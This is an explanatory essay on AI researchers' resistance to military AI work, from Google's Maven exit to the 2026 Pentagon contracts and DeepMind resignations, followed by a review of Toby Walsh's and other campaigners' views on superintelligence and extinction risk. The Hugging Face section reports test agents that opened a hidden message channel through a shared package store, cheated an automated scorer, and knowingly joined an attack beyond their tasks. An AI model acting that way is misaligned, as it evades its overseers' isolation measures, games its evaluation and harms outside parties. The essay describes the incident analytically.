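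Each respondent considered two of three kinds of military work and rated their support for researchers in their country doing each, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

| Military work | Average answer | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Most researchers, then, objected only to a particular kind of military work. Their view was closer to Walsh's than to the Google employees' demand that the company stay out of "the business of war". Maven, which analysed surveillance video to help with targeting, falls somewhere between the first two rows. Even so, 59% supported Google's decision to leave the project and only 9% opposed it.

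The researchers also asked what people would do if their own organisation decided to build lethal autonomous weapons. Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in public. Among those who opposed such work, 75% said they would avoid doing it themselves and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing.

The survey is good evidence of opinion in 2019 but weaker evidence of how many people would resign, because respondents were describing a hypothetical case and gave up nothing by answering. At Google, thousands of people signed the letter and about a dozen left, although the comparison is imperfect because Maven was not an autonomous weapon and Google backed down before most of the signers had to decide whether to leave. People who answered the survey were also more likely to work at universities than those who did not, so many of them had no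 arms contract to resign over.

### Maven without Google, and the case for military work

The employees changed what Google did, but the Pentagon carried on with Maven and still ran drone footage through image-recognition software. Palantir took over much of the work, and in May 2024 the US Army awarded it a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of the programme.

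In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued in the announcement that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on it.

There is a serious case for helping the military with AI. If authoritarian states will use AI in war anyway, a democracy whose best engineers refuse to help may have to fight with worse tools. Worse tools can also kill more civilians, because a tired analyst with too much video to watch may miss a family that software would have marked. After Google left Maven, the work went to a company whose employees were less likely to object. It is not obvious that software engineers should decide what an elected government's armed forces may use,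 and the protesters' views differed from the American public's. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to develop AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73 out of 3, while the public's average was 1.56.

The argument supports military work in general better than it supports contracts without limits. A company can help defend a democracy and still refuse to supply a weapon that picks its own targets, as many of the researchers in the survey would presumably have preferred. The argument from elected government is also weaker where no law settles the question. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so a promise to use AI only lawfully leaves decisions about them largely to Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

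### The contracts of 2026

That gap became important in early 2026, when the Pentagon insisted that AI companies let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the terms, and in late April Google did too, for work on classified networks, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

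Google's contract says that its AI "is not intended for", and "should not be used for", autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google must remove technical safeguards in its models if they prevent the government from doing something lawful. In 2018 Google could say that a person reviewed every image its software flagged, but it cannot promise that under these terms.

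The contract does not put Gemini, Google's main AI model, into a drone. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said such models are still too large and slow to run on a weapon. The researcher worried more about the precedent, because a company that has handed over today's models with few conditions will find it hard to impose conditions on more capable ones. ICRAC's signers had made much the same argument about Maven.

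Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signers asked Google to "reject any classified workloads", which they called the only way to guarantee that the company would not be associated with inhumane uses. The demand is broad, but it has some logic because employees cannot check how the military uses a model on a network they cannot see.

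This time Google did not retreat. It told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, gave several reasons for the difference. Layoffs had made employees less secure, and managers thought AI might replace some of them. Google had also learnt from 2018 and shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. The DeepMind researcher said some employees did not know about the 2026 letter.

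Belfield had identified most of these weaknesses six years earlier, but he had not foreseen how much competitors' decisions would matter. In 2018 an engineer who disliked Maven could leave for a company without such a contract. By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all agreed to similar terms, so threatening to leave Google for a rival made much less moral sense, and Google could say it was only doing what the others did.

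Pressure still had some effect at OpenAI, where employees protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The contract appeared to include a guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance within the United States, which Google's lacked. Bullock did not mention a similar guarantee about weapons.

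### Resignations at Google

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had tried to stop Google from signing the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes how he lobbied the company's most senior people. Turner writes that more than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He also drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms for Google to offer the Pentagon instead. Hassabis passed the document to senior policy staff, and Turner heard nothing more of substance before Google signed.

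Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, and he also signed a court brief backing Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner believes Dean could have stopped Google's deal by threatening to leave, and criticises him for staying "despite his pledge". The dispute depends on how one reads the pledge's vague promise not to "support" such weapons. Dean has kept the promise if it covers only work on the weapons themselves, but his position is awkward if it also covers supplying a general-purpose model without enforceable limits.

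It is also uncertain whether Turner's proposal could have succeeded. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits and might well have done the same to Google. But the Pentagon would have found Google much harder to do without if both companies had refused.

In June, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android, resigned over the military contracts. He accused Google's management of losing its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). He told colleagues that the company still had "very good" people but that they had less and less influence on its direction, TechSpot reported.

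Other employees tried to address the lack of a union, which Belfield had identified as a weakness in 2020. On 5 May DeepMind staff in Britain asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted to stop Israel and the US military from using Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

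Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October. She objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel as a whole, not just to autonomous weapons. She feared that the technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war", she told Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Biddle contrasts her with the AI researchers who had quit that autumn because they feared AI might turn against humanity. Liguori also challenged Google's restrictions on what former employees could say and helped to make the company reverse them, according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

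Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned from DeepMind, does not fit this contrast. The BBC reported in October that he objected to weak oversight of the military's use of AI and also doubted that Google was fit to build superintelligence.

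## Opposing the weapons while doubting superintelligence risk

Toby Walsh has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade while arguing in print that people worry too much about superintelligence. Since at least 2016 he has expected machines to overtake people, and his reasons for staying calm about it have changed.

### Runaway machines and "stupid AI"

The mathematician I.J. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build an improved version of itself, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argued that such an explosion was improbable. He predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would grow exponentially and exceed ours by orders of magnitude.

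He gave six arguments, including that faster chips alone do not bring intelligence, just as a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. He also argued that human intelligence is just one point on a long scale, and that there is no obvious reason to treat it as the tipping point. Intelligence may also have natural limits, he argued, and there are some problems that no computer can solve, however fast it runs.

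His other two arguments matter more. The first is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns it. Deep learning had become much better at recognising speech, but people, not the systems themselves, had made every improvement to deep learning. The second is that self-improvement may bring diminishing returns. If a machine's first redesign adds half of its original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, and never reaches twice its original level, however many times it redesigns itself.

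The sum is right, but Walsh had no evidence that gains would shrink at that rate. If each redesign added a steady 10 per cent instead, growth would be exponential. Roman Yampolskiy replied to all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) and thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that an AI might represent problems better than people do, not just think faster, which answers the point about the dog.

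Walsh's description of deep learning is also out of date, because AI systems now help to improve AI. This does not prove that growth will run away, but it has alarmed his profession. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

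Walsh ended the 2016 paper by saying that "even quite limited AI" would probably change war a great deal. He returned to the point the next January, after a conference on beneficial AI, when he told Conn (2017) in *Toby Walsh Interview* that armies would begin by fielding "stupid AI". He said it would be unable to tell combatants from civilians or follow the laws of war, and that despots and terrorists would use it or hack it.

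He also disagreed with colleagues who saw value alignment, the task of making AI systems act on human values, as a problem for the distant future. He pointed to the chatbot Tay, which had produced racist and sexist posts, and to software that discriminated against Black people when recommending criminal sentences. He said that superintelligent systems would only amplify such problems, and that solutions found for simple systems might later help with more intelligent ones.

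### Three reasons not to worry

By 2025 Walsh was defending a different claim. In an essay republished that year by ACS, an Australian association for computing professionals, he repeated Good's prediction without disputing it and wrote that it would be "conceited" to think computers could match our intelligence but not surpass it. He had put the date at 2062 in a 2018 book of that title. He later wrote in the Big Issue's *Will AI be the end of humanity?* that he might now call the book *2042*.

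He gave three reasons for not being greatly concerned. The first was that intelligence brings wisdom and humility. The second was that superintelligence already exists, since people collectively know how to build a nuclear power station though no individual does, and this collective intelligence has not ended human affairs. The third was that competition keeps such intelligence in check, as it does with Apple and Samsung, provided that governments set rules.

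In 2016 Walsh doubted that machine intelligence would undergo runaway growth, and in 2025 he doubted that sharing the world with cleverer machines would be dangerous. The second claim needs its own support, and the appeal to wisdom gives it little. If intelligence reliably brought wisdom, cleverer machines would need less aligning. That fits badly with his view in 2017 that superintelligence would make alignment harder, and with his remark at the 2025 Sydney Writers' Festival, in UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity*, that "we have to align AI with our values".

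In the ACS essay, Walsh quotes Geoffrey Hinton's argument that the less intelligent party hardly ever controls the more intelligent one. Walsh answered that babies control their parents and that American presidents are not smarter than all their citizens. But parents obey a baby because they love it, and clever citizens obey a president because other people enforce the laws. For us to control a superintelligence, it would have to care about us in a similar way or face someone able to enforce rules against it, and its intelligence would not ensure either. Walsh conceded that "in broad terms, Hinton has a point", since apes and ants now depend on our goodwill.

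He also excluded "agency", the ability to act in the world, from his reassurance, and wrote that it would be very irresponsible to give AI agency over critical infrastructure or DNA synthesis. He thought existing safeguards against human criminals should work against machines too. He was troubled that companies were already selling AI agents.

### What the Hugging Face break-in adds

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They were allowed to install software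 packages, and they used a shared package store as a message board by creating folders in it.

The incident partly supports Walsh on agency. OpenAI chose to give these systems tools and set them to hacking, and the attack would not have happened without the tools. But the systems made their own way to organise out of a minor permission. Withholding agency from AI therefore requires foreseeing what each permission allows, which is much harder than keeping a chatbot away from the power grid. Hugging Face's defences against human intruders also failed to keep the systems out.

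It weakens his point about competition more. The agents ran on several different models, yet they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. However, they all stood to gain from fooling the same automated scorer, and machines built by rival companies might still restrain one another. That would not necessarily protect people, because machines could compete with one another and still harm people while pursuing their own goals.

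As for wisdom, METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. One agent judged the activity malicious and refused, according to a passage quoted on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. These systems were not superintelligent, so their behaviour does not directly test what Walsh said about superintelligence, but it does show that a system can recognise that an action is outside its task and take it anyway.

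Walsh returned to the subject in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Walsh wrote that superintelligence was "still perhaps some distance away", although AI had just solved one of the seven most challenging mathematical problems known. He also made a new argument that intelligence is not power, since a machine trying to turn the planet into paperclips would need planning permission for its factories and would face lawsuits and protesters in front of the bulldozers. This is a fair reply to the paperclip story, but it applies mainly to projects that people can see, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission.

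Walsh ranked five routes to extinction from least to most probable. The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* lists an engineered pandemic third and nuclear miscalculation fourth. The miscalculation might happen because an AI got into command systems, or because false intelligence made with AI pushed a government into a catastrophic decision. Producing such false intelligence does not require a superintelligent machine, so Walsh now ranks a danger from fairly ordinary military AI above the paperclip-maximizer scenario.

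### Bishop, Sparrow and other signers

J. Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, an AI expert on ICRAC who signed the KAIST letter, denies what Walsh grants. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, gives three arguments that no computer can reproduce the whole human mind:

- Computers lack understanding. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for arranging the characters, without understanding a word. Bishop thinks a computer does nothing more.
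- Computers lack consciousness. Over a short period, one can interpret almost any physical object as running a given program. If running the program were enough for consciousness, a cup of tea would be conscious too.
- Computers lack mathematical insight. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove.

Bishop concludes that a person working with an AI will always be more capable than the AI alone, and that the singularity will never come. Machines' limitations also make them dangerous when armed. He quotes a Human Rights Watch example in which a frightened mother runs after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise that she is afraid and that the children are playing, while a machine might detect one person running at it and two others with guns.

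He also fears that armed robots facing each other across the Korean border could mindlessly escalate a small incursion, and North Korea has nuclear weapons. Two pricing programs on Amazon escalated in a similar way in 2011, reacting to each other until an out-of-print book about flies cost $23,698,655.93. In a shorter essay, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he writes that AI may threaten humanity's existence without ever becoming more intelligent than us.

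The escalation argument doesn't depend on Bishop's philosophy, because both pricing programs could follow their rules perfectly and still produce an absurd result. His argument from understanding is weaker, because the mother's safety depends on whether the machine classifies the scene correctly, which it might do without understanding anything in Searle's sense. A machine might also outperform us without being conscious. The mathematical result Walsh mentioned also counts against Bishop's third argument, at least as a guide to what computers cannot do.

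Robert Sparrow, a founder of ICRAC, judges autonomous weapons by how much they decide. He told Jacobin in September 2026 that a modern anti-tank mine in a sense chooses its target, because it can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle, but that it is hard to get too worried about that. He said people more easily see something wrong when they imagine a system like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets. He expected armies to hand over more and more of these decisions to machines unless people band together to stop it. His interviewer, Nick French, contrasted this with that month's doomsday warnings and pointed out that AI was already killing people. Sparrow's objection does not depend on whether those warnings are right.

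The views of other signers are harder to classify. Yann LeCun, who signed the 2015 letter, has said that it will take "years, if not decades" for machines to outsmart us, ACS reports. Someone can accept that timeline and still fear such machines. Stop Killer Robots, the campaigners' coalition, wrote in 2021 that the Terminator scenario was unlikely in the coming decades "if ever at all". It also called giving machines life-and-death decisions an existential risk, according to AFP's *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, so use of that phrase does not reliably show whether a speaker fears superintelligence. No one appears to have counted how many signers share Walsh's doubts.

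### The existential-risk case against the weapons

People who study extinction had also been moving away from the idea that only a superintelligence could cause it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten human existence before it reaches even human level. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) looks for ways existing systems could worsen other dangers.

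In 2020, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He addressed it to effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. He had the impression that many of them thought autonomous weapons were unimportant.

His first argument is that agreeing on limits for autonomous weapons would be practice for governing very powerful AI. That would require rival states and their armed forces to accept limits on something each fears the others will build first. Bodies such as the OECD provide little practice at this because they leave out military questions in order to reach agreement. Autonomous weapons are the easiest issue on which military powers could learn to cooperate, because the weapons are unpopular and most AI researchers oppose an arms race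 in them.

He also argues that small anti-personnel drones could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could kill huge numbers of people with them without commanding an army. If a drone costs $100, half of them succeed, and delivery doubles the total cost, each death would cost $400 and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. That would be a catastrophe, but far from extinction. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* sets much stricter conditions for a global catastrophe, including drones that cost under a dollar each and defences that lag behind, and concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to threaten human existence.

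Aguirre worries most about escalation. An army wants to predict what its own weapons will do, but an enemy's machines can exploit predictable behavior. Both sides therefore have reason to make their weapons faster and less predictable, until people can no longer intervene. He argues that if replacing soldiers with machines saves *H* lives in a war but raises the probability of nuclear war by *q*, and nuclear war would kill *N* people, the expected deaths outnumber the lives saved whenever *qN* is larger than *H*. If the machines save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, raising its probability by one in 20,000 is enough to cancel the benefit.

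The arithmetic shows that even a small increase would matter, but it gives no reason to expect one. A government that loses a drone may have less reason to retaliate than one that loses a pilot, so *q* could be negative.

Other effective altruists objected to the campaign itself. After the founders' letter of 2017, Kyle Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* urged the movement not to spend effort on a ban. A critic of the section *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* in Aguirre's essay argued that hard moral choices in designing a weapon are no reason to avoid it. The critic said campaigners would have to show that designers would choose badly enough to make the machines less ethical than the alternatives, and added that advanced AI would almost certainly make such decisions one day, so "we better figure it out".

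Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Aguirre's essay, thought it plausible that all legislation in this area was a bad idea, and that FLI had not shown that more of it would help. This is a serious objection to the rehearsal argument, because a failed rehearsal also sets a precedent. If autonomous weapons are the easiest case, the vague mandate that states agreed on in Geneva in November 2026 is a bad sign for the harder ones.

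### The same quadcopter in both framings

The armed quadcopter of the 2015 letter looks different depending on which concern one starts from.

| | The campaigners' framing | The existential-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | It attacks a civilian by mistake, or finds exactly the people a warlord wants dead | Rival machines escalate faster than people can stop them, or states get used to racing each other in AI |
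| Victims | People within its reach | Potentially billions, and the generations after them |
| Timing | From its first use | In a later crisis, or when AI is much more capable |
| Remedy | A person decides on each attack, and a treaty requires it | The same treaty, valued also as practice for governing stronger AI |

The campaigners' framing requires fewer guesses about the future than concerns about superintelligence do, as *Position: AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) points out. Armies are already using machine learning to replace soldiers in many roles.

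Both camps can sign the same treaty, but they would not always rank the dangers the same way. If a warlord sends a dozen quadcopters into a village, the campaigners' worst fear has come true, but the chance of human extinction has hardly changed. If two nuclear powers field drones that attack only each other's drones, hardly any civilians are in the line of fire, but this is the contest in which Aguirre expects uncontrolled escalation. A treaty limited to weapons that target people would cover the attack on the village but not the fighting between drones.

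### Shared people and the charge of distraction

The two camps have always overlapped organisationally. FLI hosted the 2015 letter and published the interview in which Walsh worried about "stupid AI". Walsh had just signed the 23 principles that came out of the Asilomar conference. One opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and another calls for planning for advanced AI that could profoundly change life on Earth.

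Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, co-founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, also signed the 2015 letter, as did the centre's advisers Hawking, Musk and Stuart Russell, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). Russell launched the letter with Walsh while advising the centre, which studies extinction. But the killer robots he describes are ordinary machines. AFP reports that he expects them to be small and to fly in swarms.

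Signing a letter against autonomous weapons reveals little about a researcher's view of superintelligence. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the KAIST letter in 2018. In 2023 both also signed a statement, described in AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026), in which hundreds of scientists and industry figures called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent.

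Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues think that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented social, political, economic and environmental harms out of view, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* notes that some viewers made the opposite complaint when FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a film about killer drones. They called it a distraction from the real danger of self-improving AI.

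Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the first complaint in experiments published in 2025. They exposed participants to accounts of existential risk from AI and measured how much various dangers worried them. The accounts made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that fear of one AI danger must displace fear of another.

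*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, so institutions may behave differently. A foundation that pays for research on superintelligence cannot spend the same money on a campaign in Geneva, however worried its staff are about both. Publicity about extinction has had mixed effects on the weapons campaign. Hawking and Musk got the 2015 letter into the headlines but also made it easy to misread. In September 2026, the panic over Coxon's resignation gave Jacobin an occasion to interview Sparrow about drones.
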